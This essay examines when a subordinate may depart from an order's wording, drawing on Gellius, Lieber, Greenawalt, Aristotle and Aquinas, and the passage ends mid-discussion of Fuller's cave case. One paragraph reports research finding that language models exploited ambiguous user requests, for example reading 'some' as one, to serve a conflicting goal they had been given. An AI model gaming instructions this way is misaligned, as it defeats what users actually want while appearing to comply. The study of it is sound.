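# Obeying or Second-Guessing: Orders That Leave the Subordinate to Interpret the Situation

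## What does an order leave for its recipient to work out?

An order is a direction from someone entitled to give it to someone with a duty to follow it. Orders often come without reasons, and sometimes the recipient can see that the words do not fit the situation. The recipient must then decide whether to do exactly what the words require or what the superior seems to have wanted. This is an old question in ethics, and it comes up wherever people act on others' instructions, including in armies, law offices and kitchens. Aulus Gellius, a Roman writer of the second century AD, gave it a short chapter in his collected reading notes, *The Attic Nights of Aulus Gellius* (1927, translated by John Rolfe). He asks whether someone given a precisely defined task may act against the instructions if that seems likely to turn out better for the person who gave them.

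Wise men, he reports, had answered both ways. Some held that once the person responsible has deliberated and decided, nobody should act against the order, even if an unforeseen event promises a better way to the same end. They argued that a subordinate who departs from the order and fails deserves blame and can expect no mercy. If he succeeds, thanks are due to the gods, but in their view he has still set a precedent that will harm later plans, because people will have learned that commands are not fully binding. Others wanted subordinates to weigh the possible harm against the possible gain, and thought they might go against instructions to avoid losing a heaven-sent opportunity if the harm was slight and the gain was large and confidently expected. They did not worry about the precedent as long as the subordinate could give reasons of that kind.

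That last reply is weaker than it looks. People who depart from orders nearly always believe they have good reasons, even when they are wrong, so limiting the precedent to good reasons rules out very little. But the stricter camp's argument is also incomplete, because it considers the harm done by departures and ignores the harm done by carrying out an order that has stopped making sense.

The more permissive camp also advised subordinates to consider their superior's temperament, and to keep to the letter of an order from a harsh and implacable commander. Gellius's examples are Postumius and Manlius, two proverbially severe Romans; Manlius put his own son to death for disobeying him. Rudolf Till, a classicist who traced the background of the passage to Stoic writing on duty, observes in *Der Befehl* (1973) ("The Order") that this advice turns a question of principle into one about a particular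 person. Gellius's own reason for the advice, that the subordinate will have to answer to this man, suggests that it may be no more than prudence. But temperament is also evidence of what a commander wants. If he punishes every deviation, his subordinates have good grounds to think he wants his orders followed to the letter, even when that serves him badly.

Gellius then tells how Publius Crassus Mucianus, consul in 131 BC, was preparing to besiege Leucae, a town in Asia Minor, and needed a long, stout beam for a battering ram. Crassus had seen two ship's masts in an allied city, and he wrote to the chief engineer there, telling him to send the larger. When the engineer learned what the mast was for, he sent the smaller one because he thought it would make a better ram and be easier to transport. Crassus summoned him, asked why he had not sent the mast he was told to send, ignored his reasons,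 and had him stripped and beaten with rods. In Crassus's view, a commander lost his authority if people could answer his orders with plans he had not asked for.

Gellius never tells us whether the smaller mast really was better. Till stresses that the engineer was a respected man from a free city allied with Rome, that he had the expertise the job required, and that he had some reason to expect a hearing. Crassus was known as an accommodating judge, who had learned the province's Greek dialects well enough to answer litigants in their own. Till thinks the engineer's basic mistake was to suppose that a consul would treat him as an equal and responsible partner on a technical matter.

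Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist, argues both sides in *A Record of Some Ambassadors*. He first agrees with Crassus that people who obey by choice undermine the power of command. He then suggests that such narrow obedience suits only precise and routine orders, and says he had seen superiors reprimand commanders for following the king's written orders when circumstances called for something else. He also suggests that Crassus was inviting the engineer's opinion when he wrote to him as an expert and explained what he meant to do with the mast. This is a good point, but it depends on who told the engineer the purpose, which Gellius does not say. If Crassus volunteered it, his letter looks partly like a request for a suitable beam, but if the engineer learned it from a messenger, Crassus had asked only for the larger mast.

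### Letter, immediate intent and purpose

People who argue about what Crassus "meant" can easily be arguing about different things. The *letter* of an order is what its words require in their ordinary sense, here to send the larger of the two masts. The *immediate intent* is the particular act the superior had in mind, here also to send the larger mast. The *purpose* is the result the act was supposed to bring about, here a ram that would breach the walls of Leucae.

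Crassus wrote what he meant, and to serve the order's purpose the engineer departed from both its letter and Crassus's immediate intent. The case would be much easier if Crassus had wanted the smaller mast and had written "larger" by mistake. An engineer who realised this and sent the smaller mast would have departed only from the letter, and Crassus would have received exactly what he wanted.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to pin down, because one purpose often serves another. Crassus wanted a mast in order to have a ram, a ram in order to take Leucae, and Leucae in order to put down Aristonicus, who was claiming the kingdom of Pergamum against Rome. The American legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, whose *From the Bottom Up* (1997) is a long study of informal instructions, notes that one can describe the objective of an instruction at different levels. The broader the purpose a subordinate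 considers, the more departures from the order it will seem to justify. An engineer who thinks the siege is a mistake could even claim to serve Crassus by sending no mast at all.

### Soupmeat and dice

One might think that trouble of this sort comes from careless orders, and that a superior who took more pains could prevent it. Francis Lieber, a nineteenth-century American jurist, argued that no amount of care would be enough. His example in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* is a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". The servant has to understand at least eight things that she has not mentioned:

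- He should go now, or when he has finished his other work, or at the usual hour tomorrow if it is already evening.
- The money is for the meat and is not a present.
- He should buy the kind of meat that this household normally uses for soup.
- It should be the best he can get at a fair price.
- He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, and not to some needlessly distant place.
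- He should bring back the change.
- He should not add anything unpleasant or harmful to the meat on the way home.
- The meat is for the family and not for him.

Lieber argues that the housekeeper would be no better off if she had spelled all this out to avoid misunderstanding, because each specification would need new ones, such as what price is fair or which stalls count as convenient. He mentions nursery stories about a pedant so anxious to be absolutely clear that he can never finish asking for anything, and starves. William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition, added a real case. After a boiler explosion on a Thames steamer killed a fireman in 1838, the coroner's jury returned a finding so detailed that it specified ten gallons of scalding water and half a bushel of burning cinders. The court held the finding defective because it did not state the day of the explosion or the time of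 the man's death.

Lieber concludes that "somewhere we needs must trust at last to common sense and good faith". American law schools have long used his errand as an example, and later writers, Greenawalt among them, have extended it to cover months of changing circumstances. William Eskridge (1995) explains in *Fetch Some Soupmeat* that the original seems so plain because two conditions hold, either of which can fail without the other: the housekeeper and the servant start from the same assumptions, and those assumptions turn out to be true as he goes about the task.

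Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a similar example from the philosophy of language in a note in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone tells him, "Shew the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. Surely he need not have. He probably never thought of dice, yet his objection is honest. This complicates the idea of immediate intent, because the superior never thought about most of what the order rules out. The subordinate therefore has no complete intention to copy and has to work out what the superior would have said if someone had raised the matter.

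Lieber treats the incompleteness of an order as a limit that people have to put up with, while Wittgenstein mostly doesn't see it as a defect. "Stand roughly here" can work well without a chalk line, and an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, which are far fewer than those a philosopher can imagine. He writes that a signpost is in order if it fulfils its purpose "under normal circumstances". That seems right about most orders. The hard cases arise when circumstances are not normal, or when the person giving the order and the person receiving it disagree about what is normal.

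### Four ways the letter can fail to fit

An order may contain a slip, where the superior has one thing in mind and writes another. In an obvious case, an employer's note tells a housekeeper to shop at 3:00 a.m. She almost certainly means the afternoon, and Greenawalt thinks faithful performance follows the time she intended. Other slips are only probable. Suppose the note says "Monday", but the housekeeper usually shops on Tuesday and his employer is known for mixing up her days, so he puts the chance that she meant Tuesday at 55%. Greenawalt suggests that the housekeeper might still do well to go on Monday, because getting the day right was the employer's responsibility, and if he guesses wrong, she will forgive him much more readily for following what she wrote than for correcting a mistake she never made. So even when the aim is simply to recover the superior's immediate intent, the best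 guess about it does not always settle what to do.

An order can be ambiguous, with words that fit more than one act. Lieber cites a criminal case in which one honest witness swore to seeing a bench covered in blood, and another, equally honest, swore that the room had a bloody table and no bench. The object was rather high and wide for a bench and rather low and narrow for a table. A servant ordered to fetch "the bench" from that room would have been in real doubt. If one of Crassus's masts had been longer and the other thicker, the engineer would have had the same doubt about "the larger". A subordinate who chooses either object still follows the letter of the order. The dice game is a closely related case, since the order's words were so broad that they covered the game.

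*A change the superior did not foresee.* The order was clear and said what the superior meant, but the situation has since changed. Suppose the larger mast had split after Crassus wrote his letter. Sending it would have followed his words and his immediate intent but left him without a ram. The engineer could then rely only on the order's purpose, if he knew it. Armies now try to make sure that subordinates know the purpose by issuing a "commander's intent", a short statement of what an operation is for. A subordinate who departs from the wording here has a defence that Crassus's engineer lacked, because the superior never made a decision about the situation that arose.

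Sometimes the letter of an order only appears not to fit the situation, because the superior has a reason he kept back. Crassus might have known something about the walls of Leucae that called for a heavier ram, or he might have planned to cut the larger mast in two and use both halves. Facts like these, which the superior has and the subordinate does not, are *withheld context*, and a subordinate who "corrects" an order based on them spoils it. But an order with a hidden reason behind it can look just as puzzling to the subordinate as one that is simply mistaken.

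The real engineer was in this last situation. Gellius mentions no slip, ambiguity or change of circumstances. Crassus had seen both masts and picked one. Either he had a reason he did not give, or he was wrong about which mast would make the better ram. The engineer acted as though Crassus could only be wrong. That looks a lot like *second-guessing*, which means replacing the superior's decision with what one thinks it should have been.

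In all four situations, the obvious remedy is to ask. This often works, and when asking is easy there is little excuse for guessing. But asking can also do harm. Montaigne mentions the kings of Persia, who gave their lieutenants so little discretion that the lieutenants sought guidance on the smallest matters. In so large an empire, the delays often did considerable damage.

### Why this is a different problem from unlawful orders

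Most public argument about disobeying orders concerns illegal or immoral ones, where the guidance is comparatively firm. American military doctrine clearly requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, as Kurt Shulkitas (2026) notes in *The Discipline of Refusal*. Richard Sisk (2025), in *How a Nazi trial ended the just-following-orders defense for US troops*, traces that duty to the aftermath of Nuremberg, when US policy applied it to orders that "a man of ordinary sense and understanding would know to be illegal". Civilian officials in the United States are also legally protected if they refuse illegal orders, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, though most do not know it.

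A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners is rejecting what the superior wants, and his grounds come from outside their relationship, from law or morality, however badly the order was worded and whatever private reason lay behind it. Crassus's engineer wanted the walls of Leucae to come down, or at least acted as if he did, and doubted only that the larger mast was the way to do it. He couldn't have settled whether he was right by consulting a statute or the ordinary person's sense of what is plainly criminal. That depended partly on the timber, which he understood better than Crassus did, and partly on what Crassus knew and wanted.

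## Is departing from the words of an order the same as disobeying it?

Even if Crassus's engineer was right that the smaller mast made the better ram, Crassus would have said that the engineer disobeyed him, and the engineer could have answered that he had given Crassus what the order was for. A *departure* from an order is not doing what its words require, and it is justified when the order and its purpose warrant it. *Disobedience* is knowingly refusing what the order, correctly understood, requires. So whether the engineer disobeyed depends on what counts as understanding an order correctly.

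Greenawalt works through the problem with examples of a basketball team and a housekeeper. The stakes in both are low, which makes it easier to notice what people do and don't count as disobeying.

### The certain basket

A coach tells her players that they are three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left, and adds, "Don't shoot; run out the clock." They obey her if they pass and dribble until the time is gone, and a player who takes a shot of ordinary difficulty disobeys. But then a player named Cheryl catches the ball right under the basket with nobody guarding her. She hardly ever misses from there, and two more points would make the game nearly safe, so she shoots.

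Greenawalt asks what the coach would have said if a player had asked her beforehand whether she meant to rule out even the easiest shot under the basket. She might have said that she meant to rule out all shots, that the player could take one she was sure of making, or that she hadn't been thinking of shots like that, and only then decided whether to allow them.

If the coach meant no shots at all and Cheryl knew it, Cheryl disobeyed, even if the basket won the game. If the coach would have told her to go ahead, and Cheryl had good reason to think so, Greenawalt says that she departed from the instruction without disobeying it. But he doesn't think she carried it out, because any player would take a shot like that without being told anything, and "don't shoot" gave Cheryl no additional reason to take it. If the coach had explained in earlier games that "don't shoot" never applies to very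 easy shots, the instruction would have covered this situation, and Cheryl would be doing what the coach told her.

The hardest case is the coach who had not thought about easy shots. Wittgenstein's speaker never thought of dice either, but anyone can guess what he would have said about teaching children to gamble. This coach, if asked, might or might not have wanted Cheryl to take an easy shot. Cheryl has about a second to look for clues in the team's skill and the score. A coach of beginners probably wants no shots at all, because she can't rely on them to tell which ones are easy, while a professional coach can. And if the team were only one point ahead, the other side might gladly give up a certain two points for a chance to score three from long range. If the odds seem close, Greenawalt leans towards the literal words, as he did with the housekeeper's Monday, though he admits that the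 coach might still be furious with Cheryl for passing up the shot.

### What "don't shoot" means

The words of an order don't always settle whether someone has obeyed it, because an order can have limits that nobody states, as with Lieber's soupmeat. Greenawalt imagines that a parent sends a child to its room for fifteen minutes and a bear then pushes in through the window. Nobody wants the child to stay, and it would be odd to insist that the instruction means staying. Even the literal meaning can be hard to determine. The coach's order not to shoot obviously doesn't cover free throws, which the team often gets because opponents who are behind foul on purpose. Greenawalt thinks this limit is so plain that it belongs to the literal meaning, but one could also call it an exception to the literal meaning.

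Others would say that an order means whatever the speaker meant by it. Greenawalt has some sympathy with this view when the subordinate aims only to follow the speaker's wishes. What the coach intended is a fact about her, even if nobody can be certain of it. But a coach who never considered easy shots had no intention about them, and if Cheryl shoots and misses, the coach may sincerely say, "I told you not to shoot!" The view also has the uncomfortable implication that an order's real meaning might be something no listener could have worked out.

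Another option is to ask what a reasonable or very perceptive player would have understood, given what players could know when they had to act. This excludes information that only the coach's husband had. Even this standard may depend on who applies it. Cheryl, on the court, wants to know what her coach really wants, while someone reviewing her decision afterwards will care more about how a reasonable player would have taken the instruction. Greenawalt ends up doubting that any of these things deserves to be called "the meaning" of the order. If he is right, anyone who claims that Cheryl disobeyed because of what the order "meant" needs to say which kind of meaning they have in mind. She disobeyed the literal words, unless they have an unspoken limit. She may or may not have disobeyed the coach's intention, and in one version of the story the coach had no relevant intention.

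### From beef to chicken to no meat at all

In Greenawalt's other example, which he takes from Eskridge, a housekeeper looks after the children while his employer is away for many months. She has told him to buy soup meat every Monday at Store X, and for several weeks he does so.

Then Store X burns down, and he buys the meat at Store Y. He can no longer follow one detail of the order, but he follows the rest, and Greenawalt has no doubt that he is being as faithful to the instruction as he can be. The choice is less obvious if the housekeeper believes that another shop, Store Z, has better meat, but his employer would probably prefer Store Y because it is a more pleasant place to shop. If he goes to Store Z, he can truthfully say that he has not disobeyed her, because she never told him where to go if Store X was closed. He has only ignored a wish that she never expressed. How much weight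 he should give that wish depends partly on which of them they both regard as the expert on meat.

Some months later she writes that she is worried about the children's cholesterol and asks him to buy plenty of apples, bran and oranges. The butcher at Store Y tells him that soup beef is the worst thing in the shop for cholesterol. He could follow the wording of both instructions by buying the beef as well as the items in her letter, but he switches to chicken because of the reason she gave for the second instruction. Greenawalt adds that he should first rule out that she left beef out of her letter because she wanted him to keep buying it, and check that chicken soup is about as nourishing.

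Whether the housekeeper is still carrying out the original order depends on what he and his employer understood by "soup meat". If they meant any meat suitable for soup, he is. If they meant beef, he isn't complying with that order taken by itself, but he is following its spirit in light of what each of them has found out. Greenawalt distinguishes this from the case of the burned-down shop, because the housekeeper could still buy beef. Some cases fall in between. For example, if Store X had stayed open but got worse under new management, he could still shop there, but it would no longer be the shop she had in mind.

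Finally the city introduces rationing. The family gets a limited number of coupons, and the housekeeper decides that meat is an extravagance and buys other filling food. Greenawalt thinks it is more illuminating to say that the order has lost its force than that the housekeeper is still carrying it out. He is in a sense acting in the spirit of the order, since his employer wanted her children to eat well. But Greenawalt points out that the housekeeper would be buying the same things if she had "never uttered a word about soupmeat". When rationing ends, the order regains its force and he should go back to buying chicken.

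Greenawalt acknowledges that the lines between these stages are blurry. If the order still led the housekeeper to buy vegetables for soup, for instance, it would have kept some of its force. But the housekeeper does not disobey at any stage, even though by the end he is doing nothing that the words of the order require. Cheryl, by contrast, may disobey with a single shot. So how far someone departs from the words of an order is a poor guide to whether he has disobeyed it.

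### Four descriptions of one shot

In an appendix, Greenawalt sets out labels for people who knowingly don't do what an order says. They depend on whether the subordinate believes that the order and its objectives warrant what he does, and on whether they really do. Applied to Cheryl, who shoots in every row, they come out like this:

| What Cheryl believes | What is true | Greenawalt's description |
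|---|---|---|
| The coach's ban covers easy shots | It does | She disobeys |
| The ban leaves out easy shots | It does leave them out | She justifiably departs |
| The ban covers easy shots | It leaves them out | She means to disobey, but only departs |
| The ban leaves out easy shots | It covers them | She fails to comply |

A spectator could not tell these cases apart. Greenawalt is least sure about the player who means to disobey but only departs from the order's words. He prefers to say that she hasn't disobeyed, because people don't usually disobey unless they fail to do what the order called for. But he concedes that he might tell a child she had disobeyed him if she meant to and failed only because she misunderstood his instructions. This concession seems important. A housekeeper might skip the butcher out of laziness, not knowing that rationing had begun that day. His employer would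 lose nothing, but if she learned why he hadn't gone, she would have as much reason to distrust him as if the shops had been full.

In Greenawalt's view, a player who wrongly thinks the coach allowed easy shots has not disobeyed either, because she never consciously refused to do what the coach wanted. He would call her failure to comply innocent if her mistake was reasonable, and mistaken if it wasn't. He also recognizes that a subordinate can guess right for bad reasons, in which case the circumstances justify the act, but nothing the subordinate correctly noticed justifies him in doing it.

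### Three ways to defend a correct departure

These labels make sense only if an order can warrant a departure from its own words. When a subordinate departs from the words and turns out to be right, one could explain it in at least three ways: the order never covered the case, its purpose was the real order, or the subordinate disobeyed but was justified.

The clearest example of an order that didn't cover the case is the one given to the child who runs from the bear. The parent wasn't thinking of bears and would be horrified if the child stayed put. Cheryl's order didn't cover her case either, if the coach would have told her to go ahead and shoot. But the defence that the order didn't cover the case doesn't fit the switch from beef to chicken. If "soup meat" meant beef, the employer's order covered the case exactly, but she gave it without knowing something important. Even where the defence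 works, it shows only that the subordinate did not disobey. If the coach had no view about easy shots, Cheryl disobeys her neither by shooting nor by holding the ball, but she could still make the wrong choice.

The switch to chicken makes more sense if the real order was to achieve the employer's purpose, since she wanted nourishing soup for healthy children and got it. But on that view, no superior could ever order a particular means. Crassus's demand for the larger mast would have been only a suggestion about how to build a ram, and he could not have made it binding. Greenawalt observes that subordinates often have no duty to do what a superior wants until the superior tells them to do it, and Crassus's order changed what his subordinate had to do by specifying the larger mast.

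If Cheryl says that she knew the coach meant no shots at all, but was sure of making this one and thought it would help the team win, then "justified disobedience" is the right description. Her excuse rests on the same objective as the order, unlike that of a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners. But the coach had ruled out even easy shots and Cheryl overruled her, so it would be evasive to say that she followed the spirit of the instruction. Describing every correct departure from an order this way would be far too harsh, though. It would make the housekeeper disobedient once Store X burned down, and the child disobedient for running from the bear.

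None of these accounts fits every case. The best way to choose between them is to ask whether the superior had already decided the matter on which the subordinate departs from the order. A coach who has ruled out easy shots has decided it, unlike a coach who never thought about them or parents who gave an order without considering bears.

The beef is a harder case, because the employer had decided on it and the housekeeper set her decision aside. He can defend this because she had written to him about her worry over cholesterol, so he was using one of her decisions to correct another. If he had stopped serving beef after reading an article about cholesterol, he would have been just as right about the children's health but would have had a much weaker claim to be acting on her instructions.

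The engineer disobeyed if he understood that Crassus had settled on the larger mast and sent the smaller one anyway, however good the ram was. If he mistook the letter for a request for a suitable beam, Greenawalt's phrase "failed to comply" describes him better.

### Can a broad enough purpose excuse anything?

On this view, an order's purpose still matters, especially when the superior has not decided the point, so it also matters how broadly the subordinate describes that purpose. When Cheryl shot, she was pursuing the coach's objective if it was to win the game, but not if it was to keep the ball away from the other team for as long as possible. A housekeeper who decided that his employer ultimately wanted her children to be happy could spend the meat money on a trip to the circus and say he had carried out his instructions.

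People can reason like this in good faith. Meers (2023) describes "creative non-compliance" during the UK's COVID-19 lockdowns, in which people who broke the restrictions justified themselves by appealing to the spirit of the rules. Many of them may have been sincere, but sincerity doesn't help much if everyone can choose how broadly to describe that spirit.

The best reply builds on what Greenawalt says about rationing. The housekeeper buys meat at Store Y because his employer told him to buy soup meat. Her order gives him no more reason to take the children to the circus than he had before. The same is true of every purpose broad enough to cover almost anything, because the subordinate had that purpose already. Appealing to it can't show that he carried out the order. At most he can argue that the order has lost its force, and to do that he must point to something like rationing, which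 made the order unwise to follow.

This reply does not cover every case. The engineer would have sent no mast if Crassus had not written to him, so the order clearly gave him a reason to act. But Crassus had already chosen between the masts, and that counts against the engineer. Greenawalt says the employer made her order specific because she expected the housekeeper to carry it out precisely, and she was entitled to expect that. A specific instruction is evidence that the superior has already compared the possible means and picked one. The more specific it is on the disputed point, the less room a subordinate has to pick a different means for the sake of a larger end.

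A subordinate can also use an order's broad purpose to justify pursuing a private one. Deborah DeMott, a legal scholar, suggested a version of the basketball example in which Cheryl is playing her last college game, and two more points will break a scoring record and earn her a better salary as a professional. She might sincerely believe that the basket will help her team, and the money might make that easier to believe. Greenawalt answers that a wholly inappropriate objective should not affect how a subordinate understands an instruction, but that milder ones can be acceptable. If the housekeeper's cousin owns Store Z, the employer may not mind the housekeeper shopping there, as long as the household doesn't suffer.

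### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

A subordinate who has his own aims can also follow the exact words of an order. *Loopholes*, a 2025 paper on intentional misunderstanding, opens with a scene from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered their Cossack cavalry to block a march by several thousand mill-workers from the Vyborg district. The Cossacks knew what their officers wanted but did only what they had been told. They lined up their horses as a barricade and stood still while the marchers ducked under the horses and carried on.

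The Cossacks kept to the letter of their order, yet they fit Greenawalt's description of disobedience very well. They correctly understood what taking the order as their guide would require, and they did something quite different. They may have been right to do so, since a similar confrontation twelve years earlier had ended in bloodshed. If so, their disobedience was justified. People often call this kind of conduct *malicious compliance*, though there is little sign of malice in this example.

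A person who follows the words of an order but not its intent is disobeying if he knows what was meant. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist who worked on *Loopholes*, once told his son it was time to put the tablet down, and the boy put it down on the table and kept watching his movie. "It's clear that he knew what I meant," Ullman told BOLD. A toddler who did the same thing because he thought that was what his father wanted would only have misunderstood. To exploit a loophole, a person has to know his own goal, infer the other person's, see that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous.

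That list comes from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which tested whether AI language models do the same. When a user's ambiguous request conflicted with a goal the models had been given, they chose a reading that suited the goal, for example by taking "some" to mean one when the user probably meant more. Ullman and his colleagues had written that a machine that does what people say but not what they want is no more misunderstanding on purpose than a bridge that falls down is being lazy. The comparison looks less apt for systems that pick the convenient reading of an ambiguous sentence.

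It is less clear whether doing the bare minimum counts as disobedience. *Flirting with resistance*, which collected children's accounts of resisting their parents, describes a 13-year-old who didn't want to vacuum the living room and did only the parts where people walked most. An 11-year-old usually tidied his room by throwing things into the closet or under the bed. Both could say that they had cleaned, and the first boy may have thought the room was clean enough. But he knew that his parents had asked for more, so it is hard to see him as merely having lower standards.

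### How people judge loopholes

In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had used them in the past, typically starting at five or six and tapering off at around nine or ten. One child, told "You need to do some reading", read a sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to the other one. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, but the researchers thought these were probably honest misunderstandings.

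The researchers then gave 55 adults short stories in which a parent asked a child to do something and the child complied, didn't comply or found a loophole. The adults expected the loophole to get the child into less trouble than non-compliance, by about two-thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 3, and expected the parent to find it funnier. In a pilot, 20 children aged four to ten also expected a loophole to bring less trouble. One said of a girl who had found a loophole, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant." Bridgers, Broski and colleagues followed this up in *Learning Loopholes* (2025), in four studies with 723 participants. Children aged five to ten predicted that other children would use loopholes more when their goals conflicted with their parents', and got better with age at inventing their own loopholes.

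Adults use loopholes too. According to *Loopholes*, people exploit them most often with equals and superiors, and expect others to do so when the two sides' goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences. A subordinate given an unwelcome order is in this position.

In *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), 360 participants each read twelve stories in which one adult gave an instruction to another, who was sometimes an equal and sometimes a subordinate. In one, a man's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, and he starts bouncing his basketball in the living room. In stories like this, with no moral issue at stake, participants expected a loophole to bring 1.1 points less trouble than open non-compliance, on a scale from 0 to 10, but 4.3 points more than compliance. That places the trouble they expected from a loophole about four-fifths of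 the way from compliance to open non-compliance.

Half of the participants read stories in which the listener was doing something wrong. In one, a man has taken a package from a neighbour's porch, and when his friend tells him to put that package back, he does, but takes a different one. In these stories, the loophole's advantage over non-compliance shrank to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. When Parece and colleagues asked another 150 people to compare the two responses directly, loopholes again helped less in the moral stories, but people did not judge them worse than non-compliance. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* added an experiment with 453 people on blame, permissibility and offence, in which the moral setting again made a difference.

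These findings are about how much trouble people expect, which is not quite the same as whether they think someone has disobeyed. But people would hardly expect so much trouble for a loophole if they thought obeying an instruction just meant keeping to its words. There could be several reasons why they expect slightly less trouble for a loophole than for open disobedience. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that a person who has kept to the words can pretend to have been confused, and that this stops working once both sides know he understood. Loopholes may also appeal to people partly because of how they feel about themselves when they use one. *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* describes people who find it easier to mislead than to lie even when they have no fear of legal trouble.

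Research on laws suggests that people may use different standards for judging whether someone broke a rule and whether he deserves blame. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even if he never breaks its letter. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), whose work Parece and colleagues review, described cases in which someone broke only the letter or only the spirit of a law. Participants assigned blame according to the spirit, but went by the letter when judging whether the person had violated the law. If people think about orders in the same way, many would say that the housekeeper broke his employer's order when he bought chicken but did nothing wrong. People may disagree about whether a correct departure is disobedience partly because they use "disobedience" for both judgments.

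## When may an exception nobody stated be read into an order?

An *implied condition* is a limit on an order that both sides assume and neither states. When a parent sends a child to its room, for example, both assume that the child may leave if a bear comes in through the window. Some superiors put such conditions in writing, as the British admiral George Tryon did in a memorandum to his captains, but usually the subordinate has to read them into the order himself. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than two thousand years about when he may do so. They were mostly thinking of laws, and not everything they say applies to orders.

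### What the lawmaker would have said

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity, which involves not insisting on the letter of the law, is a kind of justice that corrects the law. Laws are general, and on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers therefore go by what is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When a law is wrong in a particular case, Aristotle thinks it is right to correct the omission by saying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Later writers use *epikeia*, from Aristotle's Greek word for equity, to mean setting aside the letter of a rule in a case its maker did not foresee, in order to serve the maker's aim.

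When a general rule gives the wrong result in a particular case, Aristotle blames the subject matter rather than the lawmaker, because human affairs are too irregular for exact rules. He compares a good ruling to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. So a subordinate can appeal to *epikeia*, the correction of a rule where its general wording fails, without accusing his superior of carelessness.

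Aristotle's argument fits general orders better than specific ones. The employer who told her housekeeper to buy soup meat every Monday had made a rule, much like a law, for months of Mondays about which she knew nothing. Crassus's order was about two particular masts that he had seen. The engineer therefore had to argue that Crassus had misjudged the case he was deciding, not that the order was too general, and Aristotle's argument doesn't help with that. Aristotle's question would have made sense again if the larger mast had split after Crassus wrote.

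"What the legislator would have said" is also ambiguous. It could mean what that particular person would have said, with all his habits and prejudices, or what a good legislator would have said in his place. The difference may matter little to Aristotle, who is describing a virtue and assumes that the equitable person wants what is just, but it matters a great deal to a subordinate. An ideal consul might have thanked the engineer for his advice, but the real one had him beaten. On matters that are the superior's to decide, the subordinate owes obedience to the actual superior rather than an ideal one.

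Aristotle adds that an equitable person tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side. A child who exploits a loophole does the opposite, using the letter of a rule to get more. Aristotle's observation also gives us a reason to be suspicious of a subordinate whose appeals to the spirit of his orders repeatedly benefit him.

### The gates of the besieged city

In *Summa Theologiae*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas asks whether someone subject to a law may act outside its letter. He gives the example of a besieged city where the law requires the gates to stay shut. The enemy is chasing some citizens outside the gates, and the city's defence depends on them. Aquinas says the people inside should open the gates, against the letter of the law, to preserve the common welfare that the lawgiver intended.

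He then strictly limits this permission. The harm has to be so evident that the lawgiver must have intended something else. If there is doubt, the subject should keep to the letter or consult those in charge. Only the ruler may decide whether following the letter does more harm than good, because he has the authority to grant dispensations. The exception is a sudden danger that leaves no time to reach him, in which case the necessity itself counts as a dispensation.

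The harm must be evident to guard against mistakes about what the lawgiver wanted, and the danger must be sudden to protect the ruler's authority even when the subject is right. A subordinate can therefore understand his superior's purpose perfectly and still not be entitled to act on it alone. Crassus's engineer, for example, may have known more about battering rams than Crassus did, but nothing in Gellius's story suggests that he couldn't have written back to say so before he sent anything.

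In his discussion of *epieikeia*, Aquinas considers the objection that anyone who neglects the letter of a law is judging the law, which is not his place. He replies that a person judges a law if he claims that it was badly made, while someone who says only that its letter should not be followed in this case is judging the case. This distinction is a useful test for second-guessing. The guard who opens the gates can agree that the order to shut them was good, but the engineer, if he understood Crassus's order, could not have sent the smaller mast while agreeing that the larger one was the right choice.

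In the same discussion, Aquinas imagines a madman who has left his sword with someone and demands it back in a fury. The law requires people to return what they are keeping for others, but returning the sword would plainly be wrong. Aquinas says that it is for the ruler to interpret the law in doubtful cases, but that in obvious ones there is no need to interpret it, "only a need to carry it out". On this view, the guard who opens the gates needs no excuse, because he hasn't disobeyed.

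The case of the gates is harder than Aquinas makes it look, though. A city under siege keeps its gates shut because the enemy may be right behind whoever is asking to come in, as they are in his example. The guard can easily see what the city will lose if he leaves the men outside, but he may be much worse placed to judge what it risks if he lets them in. So he needs both evident harm from following the order and some reason to think that the danger it was meant to prevent is absent, or at least smaller than that harm.

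Aquinas's account is also hard to apply to ordinary orders. He holds that a law gets its force from serving the common welfare, and has no power to bind to the extent that it fails to do so. An employer's orders need not serve anyone's welfare except her own, and she is entitled to have bad soup if she wants it. Her housekeeper can't conclude that the employer didn't mean an order from the fact that it does harm, because superiors often give orders they know will do some harm.

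Lieber and Aquinas both thought that nobody could state every qualification to an order. Aquinas added that even a lawmaker who could foresee every case should not list them all, because the list would cause confusion. A sensible superior would also avoid listing every exception, so her failure to mention any is weak evidence that she wanted none.

### The housemaid and the cave explorers

*The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (Fuller, 1949) describes an invented criminal case. A landslide traps five explorers in a cave. Doctors tell them by radio that they have little chance of surviving until the rescue without food. One of them, Roger Whetmore, suggests casting lots to decide whom to eat, then changes his mind. The others throw the dice for him, he loses, and they kill and eat him. The law reads: "Whoever shall willfully take the life of another shall be punished by death." Fuller wrote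 an opinion for each judge of an imaginary supreme court.

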